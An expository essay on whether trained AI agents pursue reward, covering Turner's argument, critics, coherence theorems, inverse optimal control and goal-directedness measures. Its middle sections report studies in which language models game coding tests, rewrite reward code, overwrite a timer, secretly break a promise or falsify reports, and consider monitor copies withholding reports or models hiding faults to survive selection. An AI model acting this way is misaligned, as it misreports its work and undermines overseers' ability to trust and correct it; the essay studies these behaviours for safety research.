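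Turner illustrates the point with someone who eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to see my friends". None of these thoughts is about reward. If the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would have strengthened that thought and made them slightly more inclined to act for the sake of reward. Turner therefore accepts that training can produce an agent that seeks reward, but the most direct route starts with one that already acts on thoughts about reward.

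He then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Eventually the robot works out that the button controls its training. If the robot pressed the button, it would strengthen its own tendency to press it, but all its past training has strengthened habits that concern rubbish, so it has no obvious reason to start. It might still want to control the button to stop people from changing the robot, but that would be a different motive from wanting reward.

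One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects exactly as much as getting reward. He adds that evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but people do not make that their overriding aim.

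Another objection is based on theorems showing that certain algorithms eventually find the best policy for a reward function. Suppose a drug on the other side of the world, 100 steps away, gives a reward of 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, that reward is worth about 366 now. If nothing at home is worth that much, an algorithm covered by the theorems will end up travelling to get the drug. But the theorems assume that the learner has a complete map of the world or keeps trying every action in every situation. A real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself, so Turner concludes that the theorems don't apply to agents of practical interest.

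He also expects capable agents to protect the goals they already have. A robot that cares about tidy rooms and understands its training can predict that pressing the reward button would make it care about the button instead. The rooms would then stay dirty, so the robot has a reason not to press it.

Turner concluded that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, would not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake, though they might care about it a little. In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods.

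### How much does the essay deny?

*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a reply that largely agrees with Turner, makes the more cautious claim that training a policy with current methods does not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximise the reward function. The CoinRun agents are enough to show this, because they ran past the coins that would have earned them reward.

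In a comment under the same reply, a reader separates several claims that are easy to confuse. The claim that an agent does not maximise reward could refer to the original reward function, such as points for coins, or to the number that reaches its learning algorithm, which it could raise by tampering. An agent might be determined to collect coins, for example, but have no interest in overwriting its score. "Maximise" could mean having an explicit goal or only behaving as if one had it. The claim could also cover today's systems or all future ones.

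The reply also points out that reinforcement learning researchers themselves pursue reward, by trying many algorithms and keeping the ones that produce high scores. If a method reliably produced agents with a goal that missed some of the reward, researchers would have a reason to replace it. Turner thought this pressure was probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward, but it does mean that selection of agents continues beyond a single training run.

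### When reward and the task come apart

In the top comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that once a system understands the world well, it will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task, so training will tend to favour choosing actions that way.

This reasoning depends on a mismatch between reward and the task, which in practice almost always exists. Suppose people grade a model's answers, and in 3 cases out of 100 they prefer a confident mistake to the truth. A model that always aims at the truth gets 97 good grades, while one that aims at good grades and predicts its graders' preferences accurately gets 100. Turner's point about red objects and goals holds only while the things that accompany reward always do so. In these three cases truth does not accompany reward, so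 training favours the model that aims at grades.

How strongly it does so depends on what the model already tends to do. Let p be the probability that the model acts to please its graders instead of simply doing the task, and suppose that a parameter θ controls it through the usual formula p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). If pleasing the graders earns R₁ on average and doing the task earns R₀, the expected reward is

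J = pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀

and its slope is

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)

If the difference in reward is 0.03 and p is 0.1, the slope is 0.0027, and training would raise p slowly but steadily. If p is one in a million, the slope is about 0.00000003. The model would probably never try to please its graders in 10,000 attempts, so it would have nothing to learn from.

A similar disagreement arose in the comments over an agent that receives its reward as one of its inputs. A curious agent might notice that its behaviour affects this number and wonder whether to try to increase it. If an agent that answers "yes" would collect more reward, training seems to push towards "yes". The reply was that policy-gradient training can strengthen an answer only if the agent sometimes gives it, however much reward that answer would bring. Both sides are describing the formula above, in which there is a push towards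 pursuing reward, but it is negligible until the agent has begun to do so for some other reason.

Turner's defenders add that whatever an agent learns first has an advantage. If early training rewards an agent for tidying and it comes to care about tidying, then before it discovers the graders' mistakes, it may become clever enough to avoid experiences that would change what it cares about. Christiano replies that the agent would not need unusual experiences to discover the mistakes. If small mistakes are scattered throughout training, the agent will encounter them during its ordinary work.

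### Learning to follow reward inside a task

Critics also argue that model-free training can produce model-based agents. In a game with two levers, the good lever pays out 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, with a 1 per cent chance before each turn that the levers swap. A simple network with no memory can learn to pull the left lever, but after a swap it will keep doing so until further training slowly reverses the habit.

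The same policy-gradient method can also train a network that remembers its recent choices and rewards. Over many games with many swaps, the policy that collects the most reward infers when a swap has happened. Starting from near certainty that the left lever is good, one failure raises the probability of a swap to about 8 per cent, two in a row to about 48 per cent and three to about 89 per cent, so the best policy changes levers after the third failure. After training, the network can do this with its parameters frozen, because the adjustment takes place in its memory.

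The outer algorithm used reward only to adjust parameters, but it produced an inner procedure that uses reward to decide what to do next. Policy-gradient training can therefore produce agents that track reward. This result does not show that such agents are common, since the network received its rewards as input and played a game in which nothing else mattered. It also does not show whether the network would choose reward over a task, because the task in this game was to obtain reward.

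### Agents that plan

An agent that uses a model of the world to predict rewards, and picks the plan with the highest predicted total, pursues reward in a straightforward sense. Turner accepts this for systems that get most of their power from an explicit search for reward, and gives the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans this way. Some critics think this concession undermines most of his argument, because the AI systems most worth worrying about will plan. They expect more capable planners to maximise reward more accurately.

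Turner and one of these critics disagreed about an agent that has always received a reward of 1 for eating raspberries and could now cross a maze to eat a blueberry for a reward of 100. Turner argued that the agent might avoid the blueberry because it could predict that eating it would turn it into an agent that wants blueberries. The critic answered that an agent able to predict such a large change in itself could also predict the reward of 100, and would cross the maze to get it.

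The agent crosses the maze if it scores its plans by predicted reward, but it may well stay away if it scores them with a learned value function trained only on raspberries. Many planners combine the two methods. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, searches through possible moves but usually stops long before the end of the game and relies on a learned estimate of who will win. Turner disagrees with critics who call AlphaZero a reward maximiser.

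If someone reversed the scores for winning and losing, the hand-written chess program would start playing to lose at once. AlphaZero would keep choosing positions that its value function rated highly until it had much more training, except when its search reached the end of a game, where the new scores apply. It therefore pursues reward directly in some positions and relies on old estimates of it in others.

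### Language models already know about reward

By late 2025, language models were gaming coding tests so often that people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. He answered that his essay had never been about specification gaming. A model that writes the expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem has found an unintended way to pass, but this doesn't show that it cares about the reward its training algorithm receives.

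Turner still holds that reward is not by definition what a trained agent pursues, that reward functions do not represent goals in realistic settings, and that systems trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily pursue the reward signal. But he withdrew one of his arguments for the third claim. He had reasoned that an agent knows nothing about reward early in its training, so other goals would take hold first, much as children come to care about their friends long before they hear of the brain's reward system. Language models, however, are first trained on enormous amounts of text, some of it about AI systems and their rewards. Thoughts about reward are therefore available when reinforcement learning begins, so p in the earlier formula does not start near zero, and training can strengthen those thoughts.

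He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, for two further reasons. A model trained on text claiming that clever AI systems always pursue reward may do so too if it represents itself as a clever AI system. It also seems easy to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by instructing it to.

Turner has said what would prove his remaining prediction wrong. Someone would have to publish a credible result in which a model, given a clear choice between a higher reward signal without completing the task and completing the task without the reward, chooses the reward more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks. The preference would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that taught the model to maximise reward. The model would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. This test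 is demanding because even a model that did everything to please its graders, at its users' expense, would not meet it unless it also interfered with the grading.

The evidence on tampering is limited. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. It rewrote the code in only a tiny fraction of trials. Turner thinks the rarity supports his prediction. Others may find it more worrying that tampering happened at all, since no earlier task had rewarded the model for rewriting its reward code.

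It can also be hard to say what counts as tampering. One model, asked to make a calculation run faster, overwrote the timer so that it showed no time passing. This was tampering if the timer is part of the reward function, but gaming the task if the timer is an instrument that the reward function reads, like a camera. The answer depends on where an observer draws the boundary of the reward function, just as the boundary between agent and environment depends on the observer.

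### Measuring reward-seeking

If a grader rewards honest work, a model that values honesty and a model that values the grader's approval will both work honestly, so their behavior does not show which value each one has. A model's written reasoning does not settle this either. A model that writes "To get a high reward, I should do this" could want reward as an end, want it as a means to some other end, be repeating a phrase from text about AI, or loosely mean "to do this well".

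In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes. They are from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and from OpenAI. They define a model as reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour.

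They instil beliefs about the grader's preference by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, rather than by stating the preference in the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test. When they tried prompting, some models chose what users wanted and explained that graders would really reward this. For each belief, another language model writes about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, academic papers and company memos, that treat the belief as established fact. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI system acting on it, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

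One belief is not enough, however. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style of code might infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted it. The experimenters therefore set the grader against a rival. They fine-tune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers style f and, say, users prefer the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. In a shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), they define

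grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the rival prefers f

If the first copy uses style f 90 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent of the time, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both the grader and the rival has a gap of 0, and one that follows the rival has a negative gap.

Most tests used trivial styles, such as single or double quotation marks. Neither is better, so the model has no other reason to switch. The rivals were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law.

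To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. In one style, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, but less than the original model had. The method therefore seems better at detecting changes in a model's leanings than at measuring them in absolute terms.

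### What happened during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They came from a part of o3's training that used reinforcement learning to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The experimenters made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, covering every pair of parties, every style and both directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

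The grader's advantage over each rival, averaged over all the tasks, grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps between pairs of rivals, such as users and the leadership, changed much less. Getting better at absorbing documents or more obedient to everyone should have affected all the pairs, so neither alone explains the result. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

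The next experiment concerned honesty instead of style. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but it cannot finish the job without that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
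|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken promise as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests and that the tests had to pass. It made the promise and broke it without telling anyone. The results were similar in a second task, where the model had to falsify reports to avoid bad consequences.

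The late checkpoint had broken its promise at about the same rate before the fine-tuning, so the 87 per cent does not mean that the documents made it dishonest. Fine-tuning it on documents that said the grader rewards honesty cut the rate to 9 per cent, even though those documents also said that the leadership wanted the task finished. The checkpoint apparently kept its promises when it expected honesty to be rewarded.

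The late checkpoint also answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data suggested that a grader was rewarding even ones. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints chose actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of runs. However, a model can think about how people will check its work without seeking reward, since it may then ignore the grader or even act against the grader's preferences.

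The results come from a single training run of one model family and mostly from short programming tasks. The fine-tuning may also have changed the models in ways that nobody checked. If the method found no gap in a new model, the model might not be reward-seeking, or it might just not have absorbed the documents. In a test like the one with odd numbers, the released version of o3, which did have safety training, followed hints about the grader less often than the late checkpoint. It still followed them sometimes, so safety training may have reduced the tendency, hidden it, or done both.

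### Two definitions of a reward-seeker

Turner defines a reward optimizer by what it prefers, whether or not it has any idea of reward. Højmark and colleagues require a model to represent its grader and act on its beliefs about the grader, but not to prefer reward to the task. An employee who always finds out what her boss will reward, but would refuse a bonus for work she had not done, meets their definition of a reward-seeker but not Turner's. An animal that has learned to press a lever wired to its brain's reward system instead of eating could meet only Turner's.

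One copy of the late o3 checkpoint faced a choice similar to the one in Turner's test. It believed that the grader rewards honesty, so it could either expect a reward or finish the job by breaking its promise, and it broke its promise only 9 per cent of the time. This result does not meet his test, which requires the same preference across varied tasks and a model that tries to influence the reward signal itself. The honesty experiment covered only two tasks, and keeping a promise does not interfere with the reward signal. If anything, the experiment strengthens his claim that reward is not by definition what an agent pursues, because the early checkpoint had also gone through reinforcement learning, yet its honesty depended much less on the grader. The experiment has little bearing on whether reward functions represent goals, because it changed the model's beliefs but not the reward function.

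The result does weaken Turner's 2022 prediction that models would have at most a secondary interest in reward, because whether the model kept its word depended largely on its beliefs about reward. But this finding is limited to these tasks and to a comparison between the grader and OpenAI's leadership. The method only compares the grader with specific alternatives, so a model might care more about something the comparison left out. It also can't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

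### Gaming tests without a general drive for reward

A model could also cheat out of habit. If it has learned to skip difficult tests, for instance, it may do so without considering a grader. Højmark and colleagues examined two open models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with flawed tests until they learned to alter the tests instead of solving the problems. After this training, the average grader gap for one style on short programming tasks rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to game the tests more readily.

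The documents about graders mentioned none of the tricks the models had learned, so Højmark and colleagues suggest that the models had acquired a broad tendency to satisfy graders, not just a few ways of cheating.

Another experiment in 2026, which also trained these two models to game coding tasks, suggests that the tendency has limits. The models learned a wide range of tricks; gpt-oss-120b, for example, replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also gamed some new tasks unlike those in training. In one maze task, however, they usually did not look in a nearby file that contained the reward function, which they could have exploited. They improved mainly on tasks that resembled their training or where the scoring was easy to guess, whereas a model with a strong general drive for reward should have improved wherever reward was available.

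Neither model became worse in other ways. Both scored close to zero on tests for sabotage, pretended obedience and help for malicious users, apart from one weakness that Kimi K2.5 had before the training. The experimenters also tried to provoke wider misbehaviour by telling the models that cheating was terrible while continuing to reward it. Cheating fell briefly and then returned, but nothing else changed. In earlier experiments, including one at Anthropic, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage work and feign good behaviour. Nobody yet knows why the results differ. In some of the earlier experiments, the models had first been given documents that described the tricks, which may have led them to associate cheating with being a bad character.

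These findings are compatible with the 86-point gap, because that gap was measured on short Python tasks, close to what the models trained on. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some settings and not in others.

### Reward, return or survival

If a model learns to pursue something connected with its training, that goal need not be reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses the term "fitness-seekers" for AI systems that pursue any close cause of their selection, and describes three main kinds. The first seeks high reward over the whole episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward. The second seeks a high return for its current action. The third seeks to influence how the AI behaves once it is in use, even if that means getting less reward.

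For a language model that gets one reward at the end of a task, maximising reward over the episode and maximising the return on each action usually lead to the same behaviour. They can differ when rewards arrive during the task. Suppose a model can get 1 now, or nothing now and 1.5 one step later, and training uses a discount factor of 0.5. To maximise reward over the episode, the model should wait for the 1.5, but to maximise return it should take the 1, because the later reward is discounted to 0.75.

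A model that wants influence could behave like the others in training, since good grades help it get selected. It would then have a large grader gap too. Developers could tell these models apart with what Redwood Research calls an honest test, which truthfully offers a model full control of its reward inside a sealed environment. A model that wants only reward on the current episode should set the reward to the maximum, whatever happens afterwards. A model that wants influence should refuse, because developers might decide not to use a model that accepts. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and the o3 checkpoints tended to treat almost any unusual situation as a trick.

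The difference matters when developers use one copy of a model to monitor another. A copy that pursues only its own reward has no reason to hide the other's misbehaviour, and may get a reward for reporting it. If the copy pursues influence instead, it may not report it, because the developers could respond by withdrawing the model altogether.

Training away reward-seeking is also risky. Developers who catch a model seizing its reward can penalise it until it stops, but this favours any model that gives up reward now in order to survive selection. They could therefore replace a visible fault with a hidden one. Redwood Research recommends keeping some good tests out of training so that they can still reveal a problem. A company that does this may keep finding that its model is misaligned, and then has to choose between using it anyway, training against the warning signs, and falling behind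 its competitors.

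## Can every agent be described as maximising some reward?

The experiments on o3 could have come out either way, because a model may or may not act on beliefs about its grader. But no experiment could show that an agent maximises no reward, because an observer can always construct a reward that fits the agent's behaviour. Such a reward is useful only if it helps predict what the agent will do.

### A reward that fits anything

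Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give a simple recipe, the Markov-reward counterpart of the utility function built from an agent's own policy. Take any policy π that always picks the same action in the same state, and define

r(s, a) = +1 if a = π(s), and −1 otherwise

An agent that follows π gets +1 at every step, and in a task that never ends no agent can do better.

The recipe must change slightly for tasks that can end, because deviating from the policy may prolong the task and so earn more reward. Suppose a commuter always takes the direct bus, which reaches home in two stops, but would stay on the slow bus for all ten stops if he ever boarded it. Taking the direct bus earns him +1 for the choice and +1 at each stop, or 3 in total. Taking the slow bus earns him −1 for the choice and +1 at each stop, or 9 in total, so this reward favours the wrong bus. A reward of 0 for the usual action and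 −1 for any other fixes this, because his usual behaviour then earns 0, the highest possible total. If a policy depends on the past, its reward must too. A Markov reward can make a policy that chooses at random as good as the alternatives, but not strictly better.

A rock that stays where it is perfectly maximises a reward for staying put. A chess champion and a beginner each perfectly maximise a reward for making the moves they make. Saying that all three maximise some reward therefore doesn't distinguish them or predict what they will do next. The champion's reward is no use to an engineer either, because she would have to know the champion's moves before she could write it. Bowling and colleagues make a related objection to defining a goal as a desired behaviour, because the agent would then have nothing to work out and would only have to carry out the policy or restate it in another form.

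### The thermostat as a perfect optimiser

Some as-if rewards are more informative than this. Let x be a room's temperature minus 20 degrees. At each step, a heating and cooling unit changes the temperature by u, so x becomes x + u. The thermostat sets u = −0.5x, which halves x. If the room starts 4 degrees too cold, it is 2 degrees too cold after one step, then 1, then a half.

The thermostat contains only the number −0.5 and a way to multiply by it. Yet it exactly minimises the total of

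x² + 2u²

which charges for discomfort and for the use of the unit. To prove this, suppose that the lowest possible total cost from an error of x is px², for some number p. By the equation that Bertsekas uses for the lowest total cost,

px² = min over u of [ x² + 2u² + p(x + u)² ]

At the best u, the slope of the bracket is zero, so 4u + 2p(x + u) = 0, which gives

u = −p/(2 + p) × x

Putting this back into the bracket and dividing by x² gives the one-variable case of what control engineers call the Riccati equation:

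p = 1 + 2p/(2 + p), or p² = p + 2

The solutions are 2 and −1. Since a sum of squares cannot be negative, p is 2 and the best action is u = −0.5x. From an error of 4 degrees, the thermostat's total cost is 2 × 16 = 32. Correcting the whole error at once would give a total of 16 + 2 × 16 = 48, and correcting a quarter of it at each step would give about 41.

Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked the question in reverse: given a rule for control, which costs make it optimal? For a thermostat that removes a fraction k of the error at each step, suppose the cost is x² + ru². The same steps give p² = p + r and k = 1/p, and therefore

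r = (1 − k)/k²

With k at 0.5, r is 2. With k at 1, r is 0, so a thermostat corrects the whole error at once only if it ignores the energy used to run the unit. With k at 1.5, r is negative, which would reward the thermostat for using energy. This thermostat overshoots, turning an error of 4 degrees into one of −2. It still brings the room to 20 degrees eventually, but the thermostat with k at 0.5 leaves an error of the same size with a third of the effort. No cost function of this form with a positive penalty on effort makes the overshooting thermostat optimal.

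Kalman's theorem covers systems that run continuously, with a single control and quadratic costs. A stable control rule is optimal for some such cost exactly when a quantity called the return difference has magnitude at least 1 at every frequency, which means roughly that the feedback never amplifies a disturbance. The exact condition differs for systems that change in discrete steps, as *Inverse optimal control problem for linear discrete-time systems* discusses.

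Kalman's question has an informative answer because he restricted the costs. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) proved that once the cost may include a term that multiplies the state by the control, every linear rule that responds only to the current state is optimal for some cost. The overshooting thermostat, for example, minimises

(u + 1.5x)² = u² + 3xu + 2.25x²

This cost is zero when u = −1.5x and positive otherwise, so it is the control theory equivalent of rewarding an agent for doing whatever it was already going to do.

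### Must a rational agent maximise something?

For about fifteen years, writers on AI safety have argued that a sufficiently capable agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility, because otherwise it would do badly by its own standards. They call this a coherence argument. Many add that such an agent would probably seek power and resist being switched off.

The best-known coherence argument is the money pump. Suppose a man prefers a blue car to a red one, a red car to a green one, and a green car to a blue one, and will pay £100 to swap any car for one he prefers. He starts with the blue car, pays for the green one, then for the red one, and then for the blue one again. He now has the car he started with and £300 less. No utility function fits his preferences, because the blue car would need a higher number than the red one, the red a higher number than the green, and the green a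 higher number than the blue.

Bowling and colleagues raise a similar possibility for reward in a footnote. They suggest that a system that could achieve everything people mean by goals and purposes would have to maximise expected reward "at least implicitly", so there must be a way to translate the problem it solves into a reinforcement learning problem. The system would then have to behave as if it were maximising a reward, but it wouldn't need a reward built in. For example, the problem of finding the shortest route on a map can be restated as maximising total reward with a reward of −1 per mile, whether or not the route planner's program contains that reward.

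In his 2018 essay *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected to coherence arguments by constructing a utility function from any agent's policy. If every behaviour maximises some utility function, requiring an agent to maximise one rules out no behaviour. The man with the cars may be getting what he wants if he values the trading itself. The money pump harms him only if he cares about which car he ends up with and how much money he has left.

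Defenders of coherence arguments reply that training and evolution supply this missing assumption. A robot that burns fuel going round in circles will score badly in any training that grades later outcomes, and an animal that wastes energy this way will starve. Surviving agents should therefore behave as if they had a consistent ranking of outcomes. This is a good reason to expect such agents, but it depends on how they were selected and doesn't follow from any theorem about preferences alone. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker conclusion that coherence pushes agents towards having goals without guaranteeing it. This conclusion needs the same assumption, because an agent that values the swaps themselves has no inconsistency to remove.

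If an agent cares only about outcomes, coherence rules out some behaviour. For example, a driver who cares only about where she ends up cannot choose the beach over the museum when starting from home but the museum over the beach when starting from work, unless she is indifferent between them. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, johnswentworth (2024) also looks for simple environments in which coherence has consequences of this kind.

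Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems cited for the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing a strategy that is worse by its own standards, and found that none of them proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links utility to the four axioms of rational preference but does not concern exploitation. Dutch book arguments concern exploitation, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns bad strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

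Thornley argues that money pumps do not fill this gap, because an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid them. Suppose the woman who neither prefers law to music nor is indifferent between them is offered a law job at £50,000. She can exchange it for a music job, and then exchange the music job for the same law job at £49,000. Her preferences allow both exchanges, so she could lose £1,000 a year for nothing, but they don't require her to make either. She can avoid the loss by never accepting an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. If she has given up the law job at £50,000, she then refuses it at £49,000 and keeps the music job.

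Thornley proves that this rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. He also notes that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, assumes completeness in his arguments for the other three.

Some critics reply that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and that the name should cover any theorem linking any way of avoiding self-defeating choices to any kind of consistency, but that is a dispute about a word. A more interesting reply is that a woman who follows the rule behaves as if she had completed her preferences. In this one sequence of offers she does, since her choices fit a ranking with music at the top. But suppose she also tends to keep whatever job she has. If she starts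 with law at £50,000, she turns down music, and if she starts with music, she turns down law at £51,000. A ranking that fitted both choices would have to put law at £50,000 at least level with music, and music at least level with law at £51,000. No ranking can do that and also reflect her strict preference for the higher salary in law, yet nobody can pump money out of her.

Shah holds that every agent fits some utility function, while Thornley holds that an agent with incomplete preferences fits none. Both are right, because they mean different things by "fit". A function can reproduce all of such an agent's choices if it takes her starting point into account or simply rewards her for doing what she does, but not if it depends only on the options she is choosing between.

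### Testing whether a reward predicts anything

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that his argument is sound but shifts the question from whether a system can be modelled as a maximiser to whether doing so is a good idea. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had proposed a similar standard, the intentional stance, under which we are justified in attributing goals to a system to the extent that this helps us predict what it will do. Knowing that a chess program is trying to win lets us predict that it will take an undefended queen in a position we have never seen, but saying that a rock is trying to stay put doesn't help us predict anything we didn't already know.

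We can make this precise by comparing the lengths of descriptions. Suppose a robot can be in 1,000 places and has four possible actions in each. A complete list of its actions takes 2 bits per place, or 2,000 bits. If a 200-bit program for "take the shortest way to the dock" produces the same list when given a map of the building, the goal is a much shorter description. The reward for doing whatever the robot does is no shorter than the list, because it contains the list.

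*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies two problems with a measure of this kind that Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018. A system that makes a single yes-or-no decision can be described in one bit, so describing it by a goal cannot be shorter. The measure also depends only on what a system actually does, so it may count accidents as agency, such as when a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe.

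Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. In their main example, a mouse stands between two squares, with the cheese on the right nine times out of ten. The floor is icy, and the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the mouse learns that the experimenters now usually put the cheese on the left, and starts going left, it is adapting its behaviour to get cheese and so counts as an agent.

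The thermostat fails this test because the cost function that describes it perfectly in the original setup makes false predictions when the setup changes. If someone installs a unit twice as powerful, so that x becomes x + 2u, the best rule for the cost x² + 2u² is about u = −0.37x, but the thermostat still applies −0.5x. If someone instead wires the original unit backwards, so that it cools when it should heat, the thermostat keeps applying the same rule, and an error of 4 degrees grows to 6 and then 9.

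Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently for a different unit. In most reinforcement learning, they likewise count the policy together with its training process, because training adapts to a new environment but the finished policy usually does not. The network that learned to switch levers after a few failures would count as an agent by itself under this definition, since it adapts with its parameters frozen.

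MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's standard into a score. Suppose a mouse sees cheese on one side and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The hypothesis is that it gets a utility of +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it. To allow for mistakes, they model the mouse as choosing each action with a probability proportional to

e^(β × utility)

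where β measures competence. With β at 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always goes for the cheese. The value that predicts this mouse best is β = log 2, which makes the two weights 2 and ½ and so gives the right probability, 0.8. The score is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the mouse's actual choices, minus the figure for random guessing:

(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

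A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. So does a mouse that always avoids the cheese, because you can predict its behaviour equally well from the cheese's location. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β gives the same predictions.

A reward for doing whatever the agent does would get the highest possible score on this measure, because every deterministic policy is perfectly directed towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend testing only goals that concern something other than the agent's actions, such as where the mouse ends up. For the same reason, they think measuring how far a language model is directed towards the text it writes would reveal little.

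One experiment used a small grid with a cliff and a goal, and made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to four. The best policy's score, measured against the true reward, fell because more policies now did well, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing the goal. When the program instead searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its path better than the reward it was actually maximising.

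The score depends on the situations where researchers observe the agent. For example, a CoinRun agent would score equally high for the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the right-hand end of the level until someone moved the coin. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be impractical for large systems, and that a low score may mean only that researchers tested the wrong goal.

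Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In a maze without cheese, a mouse that wants cheese and one that doesn't both score 0. If there is cheese, the mouse may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and the maze may not show which. If two mice race for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They see any score as a measure of how well a formal model fits a system.

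The case without cheese is not a serious objection, because MacDermott and colleagues present the score as a measure of evidence, and an empty maze provides none. The problem of how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer, but having to choose a goal does not make the result arbitrary. Once a researcher has chosen the cheese and the maze, the mouse's behaviour determines whether the score is 0.19 or 0.69.

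If a reward is specified in advance, an agent's behaviour can provide information about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an observer who knows an agent's reward for each state but doesn't know what its actions do. The paper proves that, if all possible environments are equally likely and the reward is not the same in every state, each deterministic policy is the best one in an equal share of environments. This is because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment that favours one policy into one that favours another. With n states and m actions there are mⁿ policies, so learning which is best provides n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. For a robot with 10 rooms and four buttons, that is 20 bits, enough to exclude all but about one in a million of the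 possible buildings. If the reward is instead +1 for whatever the robot does, its policy is the best one in every building, so the observer learns nothing.

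## Which agents work without a reward function?

An observer can fit a reward function to any behaviour, so we have to look at an agent's design to tell whether it works without one. For each design, we can ask what selects the agent's actions, what changes the agent over time, and whether any part functions as a reward. A part functions as a reward if it scores real or predicted events and those scores guide what the agent does or learns.

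### Robots that react

In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks described robots made of layers that each linked sensors directly to motors. One robot's lowest layer steered it away from anything its sonar detected nearby. A second layer made it wander by picking a random heading every ten seconds or so. A third made it look for distant places and head towards them, while the lowest layer kept preventing collisions.

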